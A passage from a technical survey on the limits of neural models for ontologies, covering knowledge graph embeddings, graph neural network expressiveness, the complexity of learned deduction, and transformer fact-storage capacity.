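Only the object takes the conjugate, so swapping subject and object can change the result. In one dimension, let Ruth be 1, Tom i and "parent of" i. Then (Ruth, parent of, Tom) scores Re(1 × i × −i) = 1, and the reverse scores Re(i × i × 1) = −1. The conjugate of the relation, −i, represents "child of", since (Tom, child of, Ruth) scores Re(i × −i × 1) = 1. In general, a relation is symmetric if r is real and antisymmetric if r is purely imaginary, which means it holds in one direction at most. The score expands into four sums of threefold products of real and imaginary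 parts, so it is still a polynomial of degree 3.

RotatE, a model by Sun and colleagues, also uses complex numbers but requires each rᵢ to have length 1, so multiplying by rᵢ rotates sᵢ around the origin. The score is −‖s ∘ r − o‖, where ∘ multiplies matching entries. In one dimension, the whole family fits on a circle, with Ruth at 0°, Tom at 40°, Nina at 80° and Vera at 220°. "Parent of" is a turn of 40°, "child of" a turn of −40° and "grandparent of" a turn of 80°. "Married to" is a half-turn, which takes Tom to Vera and Vera to Tom.

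The table gives the setting that each pattern requires. "No" means that the formula has no such setting.

| Model | Symmetric | Antisymmetric | Inverse pair | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | only r = 0 | r ≠ 0 | r₂ = −r₁ | r₃ = r₁ + r₂ |
| DistMult | always | no | no | no |
| ComplEx | r real | r imaginary | r₂ = r̄₁ | no |
| RotatE | every rᵢ = ±1 | some rᵢ ≠ ±1 | r₂ = r̄₁ | r₃ = r₁ ∘ r₂ |

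The last column follows from how the models treat the object. In TransE and RotatE, the subject and the relation determine a single point where the object should lie, and the next relation can be applied from that point. In DistMult and ComplEx, a high score only requires the object's vector to point in a suitable direction, so high scores for two linked triples do not guarantee a high score for the third. The "no" refers only to this lack of a guarantee. Yang and colleagues multiplied the relation matrices of trained models of this kind and recovered rules such as "if a person was born in a city and the city is in a country, the person is a national of that country". On rules that chain relations, their method did better than AMIE, a program that mines rules directly from triples.

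Tying the object to a single point also causes problems. If Tom has a second child, s + r must equal both children's vectors, so an exact fit gives the siblings identical vectors. The same holds in RotatE. Trained models fit such facts approximately by placing the entities near each other. In a test by Yang and colleagues on Freebase data, TransE ranked the right object in its top ten 83% of the time for relations that give each subject one object, but 17% of the time for relations where a subject typically has many. DistMult scored 81% and 47%, so part of TransE's drop comes from the harder task and part from its formula.

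Transitive relations cause a worse problem. Ruth's ancestors' ancestors are also her ancestors, so "ancestor of" must satisfy r + r = r in TransE, which makes r zero. In RotatE it must satisfy r ∘ r = r, which makes the rotation 0°. In both models, everybody then has the same vector as their own ancestors. "Subclass of", which nearly every ontology relies on, is also transitive.

Both models also ignore the order of steps. If the child relation is a turn of 40° and the spouse relation is a half-turn, a child's spouse and a spouse's child are both a turn of 220°. A model that fits both relations exactly therefore makes Vera, who is Ruth's daughter-in-law, Ruth's stepchild too. Rotations in three dimensions, which some later models use, can avoid this because their order matters.

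Training does find some of these settings. Sun and colleagues found that in a RotatE model trained on WN18, the angles for "similar to", a symmetric relation, were all close to 0° or 180°. The angles for "broader term" and "narrower term" cancelled out, as they should for inverse relations. But training does not always find a pattern that the formula permits. Trouillon and colleagues tested TransE on a synthetic graph of 30 entities with one symmetric and one antisymmetric relation. It did poorly, especially on the antisymmetric relation, even though its formula allows antisymmetry.

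The table also predicts benchmark results poorly. Composition matters most on FB15k-237, a version of FB15k without the inverse relations. The published MRR there was 0.247 for ComplEx and 0.338 for RotatE. When Sun and colleagues trained ComplEx with RotatE's training method, its MRR rose to 0.319, so roughly four fifths of the gap came from the training method rather than the geometry.

### How many dimensions a ranking needs

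DistMult, ComplEx and most neural models for link prediction compute a vector h from the subject and the relation, then score each object by the dot product of h with the object's vector. In DistMult, hᵢ is sᵢrᵢ. Some other models compute h with a deep network, which can be a whole language model. Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, prove limits that hold for all such models, however powerful the network that computes h.

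Their smallest case has three entities and one dimension. Let the vectors be −2 for Ruth, −0.5 for Tom and 3 for Nina. Since h is a single number, the model can produce only two of the six possible rankings. A positive h ranks them Nina, Tom, Ruth, and a negative h ranks them Ruth, Tom, Nina. Tom is always in the middle, so this model cannot put him first in answer to (Ruth, parent of, ?), whatever network computes h. In two dimensions, if the three vectors form a triangle, there is an h for each of the six rankings.

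The general theorem is that a model needs at least E − 1 dimensions to express every possible ranking of E entities. The scores for one query form a list of E numbers. If the vectors have d dimensions, all the lists the model can produce lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the E-dimensional space of lists. The bound is E − 1 rather than E because adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The model needs at least E dimensions if it must instead give positive scores to the right answers and negative scores to all the others, for every possible set of right answers.

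Badreddine and colleagues say that industrial graphs have 100,000 to a billion entities and that embeddings typically have 100 to 10,000 dimensions, so no practical model of this kind is fully expressive. TransE and RotatE fall outside the theorem because they compute distances instead of dot products. According to the only comparable result Badreddine and colleagues know of, these models need at least E − 1 dimensions for the version with positive and negative scores, so switching to distances hardly reduces the number of dimensions needed.

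These theorems concern every possible graph on E entities, and nobody needs a model that can fit them all. Guarantees that a model can fit any graph are equally far from practice. Chakraborty, Dahal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Architectural Complexity Overrated?* that their model RELATE can separate any set of true triples from the false ones if it has as many dimensions as the number of entities times the number of relations. For FB15k-237, which has 14,541 entities and 237 relations, that is about 3.4 million dimensions. They trained it with at most 1,000, too few for the proof to apply.

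### One particular graph

Fitting a single graph can take far fewer dimensions. If no query has more than c right answers, 2c + 1 dimensions are enough to give every right answer a positive score and every wrong answer a negative one. Badreddine and colleagues derive this from a 1985 construction that turns each query into a polynomial.

With c = 1, three dimensions suffice for any number of entities. Number the objects 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give object t the vector

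(1, t, t²).

Choose a number e between 0 and 1. The query whose right answer is object u has the vector

(e − u², 2u, −1).

Their dot product is

e − u² + 2ut − t² = e − (t − u)².

For t = u, the score equals e, which is positive. For any other whole number t, the square is at least 1, so the score is negative. With e = ½ and u = 3, the query vector is (−8.5, 6, −1). Object 3 scores −8.5 + 18 − 9 = ½, and its neighbours 2 and 4 both score −½.

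For c = 2 with right answers 3 and 5, one needs a polynomial in t that is positive at 3 and 5 and negative at every other whole number. It must cross zero on both sides of each answer, so it has four crossings and degree 4. Its five coefficients form the query vector, and object t gets the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). Each further answer adds two crossings and two dimensions.

Using fewer dimensions requires more numerical precision. With a million objects, t² reaches 10¹², while the right answer scores only 1 higher than its neighbours. Standard 32-bit numbers near 10¹² are about 65,000 apart, so rounding would erase the difference. With 64-bit numbers, the method works up to some tens of millions of objects. Scaling down all the vectors would not help, because the margin would shrink with them.

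The query vector also contains u, so some earlier part of the network must already have found the answer. The construction therefore proves that a narrow output layer need not be the obstacle, but it doesn't establish how many facts the rest of the network can store. Researchers have measured that for transformers in training experiments. Badreddine and colleagues add that a large enough network could in principle compute such query vectors, but that such a finely tuned solution would be hard to reach through training. It is less certain that such a solution even exists for DistMult and ComplEx, which must build h from the same entity vectors that serve as objects. For a single relation, Trouillon and colleagues show that "married to" needs only three dimensions for any number of couples if subjects and objects may have unrelated vectors, and that their model can express it with a rank of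 at most six.

So few dimensions are enough only because the scores just need to have the right signs. Some systems combine the scores of several triples to answer longer queries, which would be easier if all true triples had one fixed score and all false ones another. Badreddine and colleagues also prove that, with such fixed scores, a graph in which each of E people is married would need at least E − 1 dimensions.

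Queries with many answers are hard to represent because each isolated answer adds two dimensions. In a general knowledge graph, a query for all humans has millions of right answers, so the formula 2c + 1 gives millions of dimensions. The problem is milder in the test graphs. In FB15k-237, the average query has about four answers, but the largest has 4,364, which gives 8,729 dimensions. In ogbl-biokg, a biomedical graph with 93,773 entities, the largest query has 29,328 answers, which gives 58,657 dimensions.

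A good numbering lowers these figures. If all humans have consecutive numbers, the polynomial needs only two crossings for them, one at each end of the block. But the same numbering has to serve the queries for all women, all chemists and everybody born in Vienna, and no order will make every such set a single block. Badreddine and colleagues used a fast method to find a reasonable order, which reduced the two figures to 1,185 and 6,051. That many dimensions are enough, and the true minimum may be lower, but computing it is intractable in general. In an ontology, an axiom about all mothers takes one line, however many mothers there are.

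To measure how much the bottleneck lowers accuracy in practice, Badreddine and colleagues replaced the usual output layer with a weighted average of four softmaxes, each computed from a different transformation of h. Averaging probabilities is not a linear operation on the scores, so the result is no longer confined to the slice. With 1,000 dimensions, DistMult's MRR on ogbl-biokg rose from 0.801 to 0.837, but about half of that gain came from the added layers, which gave 0.821 with a single softmax. On the much smaller and sparser FB15k-237, the change lowered DistMult's MRR slightly, from 0.331 to 0.311. The bottleneck therefore does affect large, dense graphs, but it lowered MRR there by only a few points. Although DistMult cannot tell parents from children, its 0.331 on FB15k-237 is also almost level with RotatE's 0.338.

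Language models also have a linear output layer, and researchers first studied rank bottlenecks there. However, each row of that layer represents a token, and a language model can write an entity's name over several tokens, so it never has to score every entity in one step.

### Rules that spread from a single case

TransE and RotatE have another weakness that adding dimensions does not fix, because it comes from the same equations that let them express patterns. Suppose the graph contains both (Tom, married to, Vera) and (Tom, colleague of, Vera). If the vectors for the two relations are m and w, an exact fit in TransE requires Tom + m = Vera and Tom + w = Vera, so m = w. The model then scores every married couple as colleagues too.

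Kim and Kim (2026), in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding*, describe this as a general fault of common models. After fitting one instance of a rule, such a model extends the rule to every case that meets its conditions. In the example, this happens because Tom's vector drops out of the equations, leaving only a condition on the relation vectors, which are the same for everybody. In RotatE, if r₁ followed by r₂ leads to the same entity as r₃ in even one case, then r₁ ∘ r₂ must equal r₃.

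Kim and Kim take their examples from FB15k-237. In its film data, the rule that a film's director also acted in its prequel holds in 22 of the 1,895 cases where both the director and the prequel are recorded. By comparison, the rule that a person's nationality is the country of their birthplace matches the recorded nationality in 1,082 of 1,422 cases. They trained PairRE, a relative of RotatE that multiplies subject and object by separate vectors, and measured how far the relation vectors were from satisfying each rule exactly. The differences clustered near zero for both rules. Many such rules have few instances. Of the 5,873 composition patterns that occur in FB15k-237, 26% have one instance and another 39% have two to ten.

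To measure the effect on predictions, Kim and Kim took rules with little support and collected the conclusions that were not in the training data. They divided the average score of the conclusions that are in the graph by the average score of those that are not. The scores are distances, so a lower score means a more plausible triple. A ratio near 1 means the model scores true and false conclusions almost the same, and a ratio near 0 would be ideal. For the film rules, the ratio was 0.927 for TransE, 0.921 for RotatE and 0.917 for PairRE. The measure is somewhat too strict, because it counts any triple missing from the graph as false, and the graph is incomplete.

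The remedy, a model called PogRE, represents each relation by a full matrix that multiplies the entity's vector. For an entity x, the rule that r₁ followed by r₂ implies r₃ then reads

(A₂A₁ − A₃)x = 0.

Here x does not drop out, because a matrix can send one vector to zero without sending every vector to zero. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) turns (1, 0) into (0, 0) but turns (0, 1) into (1, 0). One instance therefore makes the rule hold along only one direction in the space, and each linearly independent instance adds another. In d dimensions, the rule holds for every entity once it holds for d linearly independent ones, or for d + 1 entities in the full model, which also shifts, scales and rotates vectors. A separate full matrix for each relation needed more memory than the researchers' graphics card had, so PogRE shares one triangular matrix among all relations and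 gives each relation its own short series of reflections.

The improvement is modest. PogRE's ratio on the film rules is 0.869. Its MRR on FB15k-237 is 0.369, against 0.357 for CompoundE, the most similar earlier model. Kim and Kim say PogRE eases the problem but does not fully solve it, because it evaluates a rule by the number of its instances and ignores the rule's meaning. Marriage is always symmetric, but FB15k-237 has only 342 instances, far fewer than the model's 1,500 dimensions. "Located in" is not symmetric in general, yet YAGO3-10 contains 5,742 "located in" triples whose reverse is also present. On test triples with these two kinds of relation, PogRE did worse than CompoundE in three of the four comparisons.

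An axiom avoids the difficulty because its author states its scope. The family's inverse axiom covers every pair of people, even if the graph contains only one pair, so if two colleagues marry, the graph gains two facts but needs no new rule. The author can still get the scope wrong. For example, an axiom that makes everybody born in a Greek city a Greek national would be false, as Trouillon and colleagues observe of a similar rule. A learner given only triples has to estimate the scope from examples. This is also true of symbolic programs such as AMIE, the rule miner that Yang and colleagues used for comparison, which estimates a confidence for each rule.

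## Mathematical limits on logical deduction by networks

A network could store every triple of an ontology and still be unable to work out what follows from them. It may have been poorly trained, or there may be no setting of its weights that would let it make the deductions. Researchers have looked for limits that training can't overcome by comparing network designs with logics, to see which properties of a graph each design can compute. They have also used complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem takes on any machine.

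### Evaluating a class definition on a graph

A graph neural network takes a whole graph as its input. Each node starts with a vector of its labels, for instance with a 1 in the position for "doctor". In every layer, each node v adds up the vectors of its neighbours u and combines the sum with its own vector:

new xᵥ = f(C xᵥ + A Σᵤ xᵤ + b).

The tables of weights C and A and the constants b are the same for every node, so one network can process graphs of any size.

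*The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) links these networks to graded modal logic. A formula of this logic describes a node by naming a label, combining other formulas with "not" and "and", or requiring that at least N neighbours satisfy another formula. The networks can compute every property of nodes that graded modal logic can express, but none of the many others that first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", can define. Graded modal logic is equivalent to ALCQ, a description logic with counting that OWL 2 builds on, so these networks can evaluate class definitions written in an ontology language.

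The proof supplies the weights. The vector has one entry for each part of the definition, which is 1 if that part is true of the node and 0 if not. The activation f cuts off everything below 0 and above 1, and the entries follow three rules:

- "φ and ψ" is f(φ + ψ − 1).
- "not φ" is f(1 − φ).
- "At least N neighbours satisfy φ" is f(S − N + 1), where S is the sum of the neighbours' entries for φ.

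One example is the class of people with at least two children, one of them a doctor. Suppose Ruth has a second child, Leo, who is a doctor, while Tom is not. Barceló and colleagues use undirected graphs, but the calculation works the same way if each node adds up only its children's vectors.

| Ruth's vector | Person | Doctor | Two or more children | A doctor child | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
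| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first layer, Ruth's two children each contribute a 1 for "person", which gives f(2 − 2 + 1) = 1 in the third column. Leo contributes the only 1 for "doctor", which gives f(1 − 1 + 1) = 1 in the fourth. The last column is still f(0 + 0 − 1) = 0 because it uses the values from before the layer, but it becomes f(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 in the second layer. Tom has one child, Nina, so his third entry is f(1 − 2 + 1) = 0 and his last entry stays at 0. The weights are the same in both layers, and further layers would change nothing.

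The theorem is mainly about answering queries, which is less than deduction. The network evaluates the definition on the graph it has, while an entailment must hold in every situation that fits the triples and axioms. Nina has no children in the graph, so a network would label her childless, but an OWL reasoner would not, because the graph may be incomplete. The reasoner also would not conclude that Ruth has two children without an axiom stating that Tom and Leo are different people, since OWL allows one person to have two names.

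### Distance, triangles and names

Information moves one edge per layer. A network with three layers cannot determine whether Ruth has a doctor among her great-great-grandchildren, who are four edges away, and adding layers does not help if no path connects two nodes. Barceló and colleagues show that a readout removes this obstacle by adding up the vectors of all nodes in the graph in each layer and passing the total to every node. With readouts, the networks can compute every property in C², the part of first-order logic that uses only two variables but allows counting.

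Their experiments agree with the theory on easy cases, where the task was to mark the red nodes in any graph that had a blue node somewhere. A network with one layer and a readout was always right. On graphs shaped like a line, a network with seven layers and no readout scored 89%, not much better than the roughly 80% it would get by always answering no. On a property with three nested conditions, which about half of the nodes satisfied, the best network with readouts reached only 82% on its own training data and 75% on larger graphs. Adding layers did not help much. Weights that compute this property also exist, but training did not find them.

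These networks also cannot compute some local properties, such as whether a node lies on a triangle, which would describe somebody with two friends who are also friends with each other. Every node has two neighbours in both a triangle and a hexagon. If all the nodes have the same label, they start with the same vector, add up the same two vectors and have the same result after each layer, so the network must give the same answer for both shapes. A readout does not solve this, because it cannot distinguish a hexagon from two separate triangles, which also have six nodes in total. By the theorem of Barceló and colleagues, ALCQ cannot define the class of nodes that lie on a triangle either, but a database query can find its members by joining three triples.

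Barceló and colleagues left open whether readouts add anything beyond C². Hauke and Wałęga (2025) prove that they do in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, using the example of a strict ranking. Stating that "outranks" is transitive takes three variables, and C² cannot express that a relation is a strict ranking. A network can recognise one by counting. It assigns the number 10ⁿ to each person with n superiors, then adds up the numbers of each person's superiors. In a strict ranking, somebody with three superiors gets 1 + 10 + 100 = 111, which equals (10³ − 1)/9. A readout checks that the sum for every person with n superiors is (10ⁿ − 1)/9 and that no two people have the same number of superiors. This method assumes unlimited precision, since a ranking of 1,000 people requires numbers with up to 1,000 digits.

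The triangle argument works only if the nodes are anonymous, but entities in an ontology have names. In *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) give every node a unique number and require the network's answer to be the same for every numbering. Hitzler and colleagues ask for the same independence from names in deduction.

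Identifiers help less than one might expect if the network's functions are continuous, as they are in ordinary networks. Suppose such a network outputs a positive number, meaning yes, for a triangle with identifiers 1, 2 and 3. If the nodes of a hexagon are labelled 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 in order, each has the same surroundings as its counterpart in the triangle, so the output is the same. Identifiers must be unique, but very slight changes, to 1.001 and so on, can make these labels unique, and by continuity the output stays positive if the changes are small enough. The network therefore answers yes for a properly numbered hexagon, and since its answer must not depend on the numbering, it answers yes for every other numbering too.

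The argument depends on identifiers that can be arbitrarily close together. Soeteman and colleagues prove that if identifiers always keep some minimum distance, as numbers with fixed precision do, networks with continuous functions can compute every property that depends only on the nodes within a fixed number of steps. With discontinuous functions, this holds for any unique identifiers. Networks can then detect triangles, although the theorem does not establish how complicated the functions must be or whether training would find them. Soeteman and colleagues also prove that, for one class of these networks, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a network's output depends on which identifiers the nodes receive.

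### Networks that are equivalent to formulas

The theorem of Barceló and colleagues applies only to properties definable in first-order logic. A network that sums vectors can also compute properties outside that logic, such as whether somebody has more doctors than lawyers among their children. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, obtain an exact match between networks and logics by limiting how far a network can count. In a bounded network, copies of the same vector beyond the k-th make no difference. With k = 1, as when each node takes the maximum over its neighbours, the networks compute exactly the classes definable in ALC, a description logic without counting. If k can be any fixed number, they compute exactly those definable in ALCQ. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness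 of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) adds matches for more restricted networks, some of which correspond to definitions without negation.

Every bounded network is therefore equivalent to a logical formula, whatever its weights. This contradicts the sceptics' third premise for these networks, since a function of feature vectors is here also a class definition, though the definition may be far too long to read. The proof relies on there being only finitely many vectors that can occur in a bounded network. With three labels and k = 1, there are at most 8 vectors at the start, 2,048 after one layer and 2,048 × 2²⁰⁴⁸ after two.

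Precision also matters for graph transformers, in which every node can attend to every other. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that combine such attention with the neighbour sums described above. If the networks use exact real numbers, they can compute whether a graph has more doctors than lawyers but not whether it has at least ten doctors, because attention takes a weighted average, which does not change when the whole graph is duplicated. With the floating-point numbers that computers actually use, the networks can count to ten but can no longer compare two groups of arbitrary size. They then have the same expressive power as graded modal logic plus counting over the whole graph, and this result is not limited to first-order properties. The proof relies on computers rounding very small numbers to zero.

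The result does not apply directly to language models, which have information about the order of their tokens, because these graph transformers have none about the position of a node. According to Ahvonen and colleagues, transformers that process text correspond to other logics, including versions of temporal logic, whose formulas can refer to earlier positions.

### How much computation a deduction takes

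Deciding what follows from a set of axioms can take much more computation than evaluating a definition on one graph. Hitzler and colleagues asked what complexity theory implies for networks meant to do this. They modeled a network as a circuit with a fixed number of operations for each input length. A quantity is "polynomial" if it grows no faster than some fixed power of that length.

| Logic | Worst case for exact reasoning | Consequence for networks | Status |
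|---|---|---|---|
| RDFS and EL+ | polynomial time | networks of polynomial size exist | proved |
| Propositional logic | NP-hard | no network of polynomial size | conjecture |
| ALC with general axioms | exponential time | training and perfect training data cannot both be cheap | proved |
| SROIQ, the logic behind OWL 2 DL | nondeterministic double exponential time | no network of polynomial size | proved |

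EL+ is a light description logic that allows "and" and "some" but not "or" or "not". Networks can in principle perform deduction in both EL+ and RDFS, because it takes polynomial time and circuits of polynomial size can carry out any polynomial-time procedure. For chains of subclasses, the network can be written out explicitly. Let Pₓᵧ be 1 if x is a known subclass of y and 0 otherwise. For every three classes x, y and z, a unit computes f(Pₓᵧ + Pᵧ𝓏 − 1), which is 1 only if both links are present. Another unit then sets Pₓ𝓏 to 1 if it was already 1 or if any y links x to z. Each round doubles the length of the chains covered, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 classes. Each of those rounds takes about a billion units, but they all use the same few weights, which don't depend on the names of the classes.

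Reasoning in ALC is harder when the ontology may contain general axioms, which can place any class expression under any other. Suppose a program could generate perfect training examples in less than exponential time, training took polynomial time, and the trained network was always right. Running the program, training the network and querying it would then answer any ALC question in less than exponential time, which is provably impossible. Hitzler and colleagues conclude that either training the network or generating the data must be slow. This does not rule out a network that takes enormously long to train but then answers quickly, and nobody has proved that such a network is impossible for ALC. Hitzler and colleagues point out that nobody had even proved that circuits with three layers of threshold units, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on, cannot solve every problem solvable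 in exponential time.

Trained networks face an unconditional limit on SROIQ, even with an ideal training set and unlimited training time. Hitzler and colleagues call the proof, a counting argument, almost trivial. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, and so 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways to assign each input a yes or no. Circuits of polynomial size are far too few to compute all these assignments. A machine with double exponential time can search through these circuits and pick an assignment that none of them computes. SROIQ can encode whatever such a machine does, so no family of polynomial-size circuits can answer all SROIQ questions.

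Some limits remain even when networks are allowed to make errors. Suppose training takes polynomial time and data, and for each question a freshly trained network need only be right somewhat more often than a coin toss. Hitzler and colleagues show that no program limited to a polynomial amount of memory could then generate the training data for SROIQ. But both SROIQ results concern the worst case as ontologies grow without limit, so they do not give the size at which a network must start to fail, or the share of realistic ontologies on which it would.

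The limit for propositional logic is less certain. The standard problem there is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Most complexity theorists expect that no family of polynomial-size circuits solves SAT. This claim is stronger than P ≠ NP, which is also unproved, so a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish it.

Until recently, arguments for limits on networks could also assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The hypothesis is false, as Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation found by one of its models. Any limit that assumes the hypothesis, or its stronger variant SETH, is therefore no longer supported. For now, the refutation has no practical effect. Szeider calculates in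 *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could hold an input that large. The refutation also leaves P versus NP open, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. The proved entries in the table do not depend on the hypothesis. The conjecture about SAT does not depend on it either, since the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than exponentially but still faster than any polynomial.

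Symbolic reasoners face the same worst cases. But a reasoner can keep running for as long as an input requires, if it has enough memory, while a network performs a set number of operations and then outputs an answer, right or wrong. A correct reasoner that runs out of time gives no answer, which is often better than a wrong one. A network can also run for longer if it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back in, but the SROIQ result still applies if the number of steps is polynomial.

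None of these results is specific to neural networks. Hitzler and colleagues acknowledge that the results are "excessively general" and that theory has yet to explain any particular difficulty practical networks may have with reasoning. Experiments that train networks on deduction are better evidence of whether such a difficulty exists.

### Does each layer add one level of logic?

*On the Limits of Hierarchically Embedded Logic in Classical Neural Networks* (Cochran, 2025) argues for a more specific limit. Cochran arranges logical statements in levels, with simple facts at level 0. Statements at each higher level combine or quantify over statements of the level below. Cochran argues that each layer of a network adds at most one level, so a network with n layers cannot represent statements of level n + 1. Cochran offers this limit as an explanation for hallucination and limited planning in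 language models.

The argument starts from counting. A layer of w units, according to Cochran, can combine at most w statements, so it cannot represent "at least w + 1 of these statements are true". This confuses the number of units with the number of inputs that each unit has. Take w = 1 and a hundred statements, each with the value 1 or 0. The single unit

f(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀ − 1)

outputs 1 if at least two of them are true and 0 otherwise. Ahvonen and colleagues give a similar example, a graph network with one feature and one message-passing layer that recognises nodes with at least five neighbours of a given kind.

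The step from one level to the next also has a gap. It assumes, but needs to prove, that there is an infinite set of statements that a network of a given depth cannot determine. It then constructs further statements about that set.

Cochran's other main idea is to treat the network as a linear operator on a space of logical statements. An ordinary linear network would not support the conclusion, because two linear layers, W₂(W₁x), equal the single layer (W₂W₁)x, so depth would add nothing. Cochran acknowledges that the network's own computation is nonlinear and makes it linear by describing every possible internal state as a separate statement. This is legitimate, but it makes any function on a finite set linear. For example, "exactly one of a and b is true" is not a linear function of a and b, but it becomes linear if each of the four possible inputs has its own dimension, with weights (0,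 1, 1, 0). For a hundred yes-or-no inputs, the list of weights has 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Because this description fits every such function, it cannot show that a network is unable to compute a particular one.

The strict form of the claim is also false for inputs of limited size. A network with one hidden layer can compute any yes-or-no function of n bits if it has one hidden unit for each input whose answer is yes. That may take up to 2ⁿ units, but adding layers can reduce the width needed.

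Cochran is right that a finite network with finite precision has only finitely many internal states, and so cannot distinguish all possible objects. The same is true of a laptop with a fixed amount of memory. The idea of one level per layer also holds in the narrower setting of graph networks without readouts, where "has a child who has a child who is a doctor" takes two layers because the information has to travel along two edges. In a language model, every token can attend directly to any earlier one, so distance in the text does not impose this limit. A long written derivation can also involve many more steps than the network has layers, since the model runs again for each token.

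## Training experiments on how many facts a transformer can hold

Theorems about embeddings and circuits show what a network could do with some setting of its weights, but training may not find that setting. Addressing the sceptics' doubt about scale therefore also requires experiments, in which researchers make up a list of facts, train a transformer on it from random weights, and count how many it can reproduce.

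Facts differ in how much information they carry, so capacity is measured in bits. An answer chosen at random from n equally likely possibilities carries log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for two possibilities, about 10 for a thousand and about 20 for a million. Storing random answers takes at least that many bits, whether in a network or a table. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people with a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. There are 300 universities, so that attribute carries 8.2 bits, and the six together carry 47.6 bits per person. The texts also state the city where each person works, but this follows from the employer, and a fact that follows from others adds no bits if the learner finds the rule.

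### Bits per parameter

Heinzerling and Inui (2020) made one of the early measurements in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*. They turned triples from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, into sentences such as "S was born in O" and trained transformers to fill in the object. At 80% accuracy, a model with 55 million parameters (weights and constants) could hold one million facts, and one with 160 million could hold seven million. Names were an obstacle because a language model's vocabulary rarely exceeds 100,000 tokens, while Wikidata has millions of entities. Giving each entity its own token worked best, with 97% of five million statements correct, but computing the output was too slow with six million entities. A model that spelled out names piece by piece could handle all six million entities and got 90% of ten million statements right, though it often failed on long, rare names.

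Allen-Zhu and Li measured capacity in bits rather than facts. Their models had between one million and half a billion parameters, and the best of them stored 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times. With 100 presentations, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Depth and width made little difference, and neither did removing the feed-forward layers when each fact was presented 1,000 times. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training lost almost no capacity, but rounding to 4 bits lost more than half. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful passages reduced the loss to a factor of 2. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in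 the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences instead of text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so carried 704 bits. They measured how many bits the model's predictions saved in encoding the sequences. As they added training sequences, the saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused.

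The constant depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and got about 0.8. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) got about 1.6 for simple questions about invented people. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4. In most of this work, capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so twice as many random facts need a model about twice as large.

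Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, extended such a line to all of Wikidata. They estimated that memorising its 15 billion triples would take 1,000 billion non-embedding parameters and 100 passes through the data. They concluded that storing all public facts in a language model is "almost implausible" in ordinary training.

This estimate is probably too high, for two reasons. The largest model that Lu and colleagues trained had 308 million parameters outside its embedding table, so the line extends more than 3,000 times beyond the data. Their measurements also show that capacity keeps growing until about 1,000 passes. For a rough alternative, suppose every object were a free choice among 100 million entities. Each triple would then carry about 27 bits, and storing 15 billion triples at 2 bits per parameter would take some 200 billion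 parameters. Real objects are far more predictable, so they would need fewer. However, reaching 2 bits per parameter takes 1,000 presentations of each fact, and rare facts don't appear that often in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues found that their models memorised almost nothing exactly with fewer than 35 passes. Later training can also erase earlier facts. A model that could give 21% of a set of company longitudes could give none of them after it had learned who wrote which books.

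Repetition doesn't guarantee complete recall either. Changalidis and Härmä (*Capacity Matters*, 2025) trained small transformers on triples from SNOMED, a medical ontology with more than a million relations. After 500 passes through 50,000 triples, a one-layer model could recall 46,811 of them. The same model trained on 100,000 triples could recall 86,776, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the 3,189 it missed in the smaller set. Changalidis and Härmä could not explain the gap. Adding layers didn't help with these triples, and wider embeddings mainly made learning faster.

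### The narrowest transformer that recalls everything

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) suspected that short training and poor settings had distorted the earlier results. They fixed a set of facts and looked for the narrowest transformer that could recall them all.

The main data sets used by Basareh and colleagues have n entities and three relations. Every pair of a subject and a relation gets one random object, which makes N = 3n triples with no pattern to exploit. The eleven sets range from 45 triples about 15 entities to 49,920 triples about 16,640 entities. Each entity and each relation is a single token. The transformer has one layer, reads the subject and the relation, and must give the right object the highest score. Its width d is the number of entries in each token's vector. For every set, they tried at least 120 combinations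 of training settings, each with three random starting points. Every training step used all the facts, because random batches had caused sudden setbacks. A run could last up to 40,000 steps and succeeded if recall stayed at 100% for 50 steps in a row.

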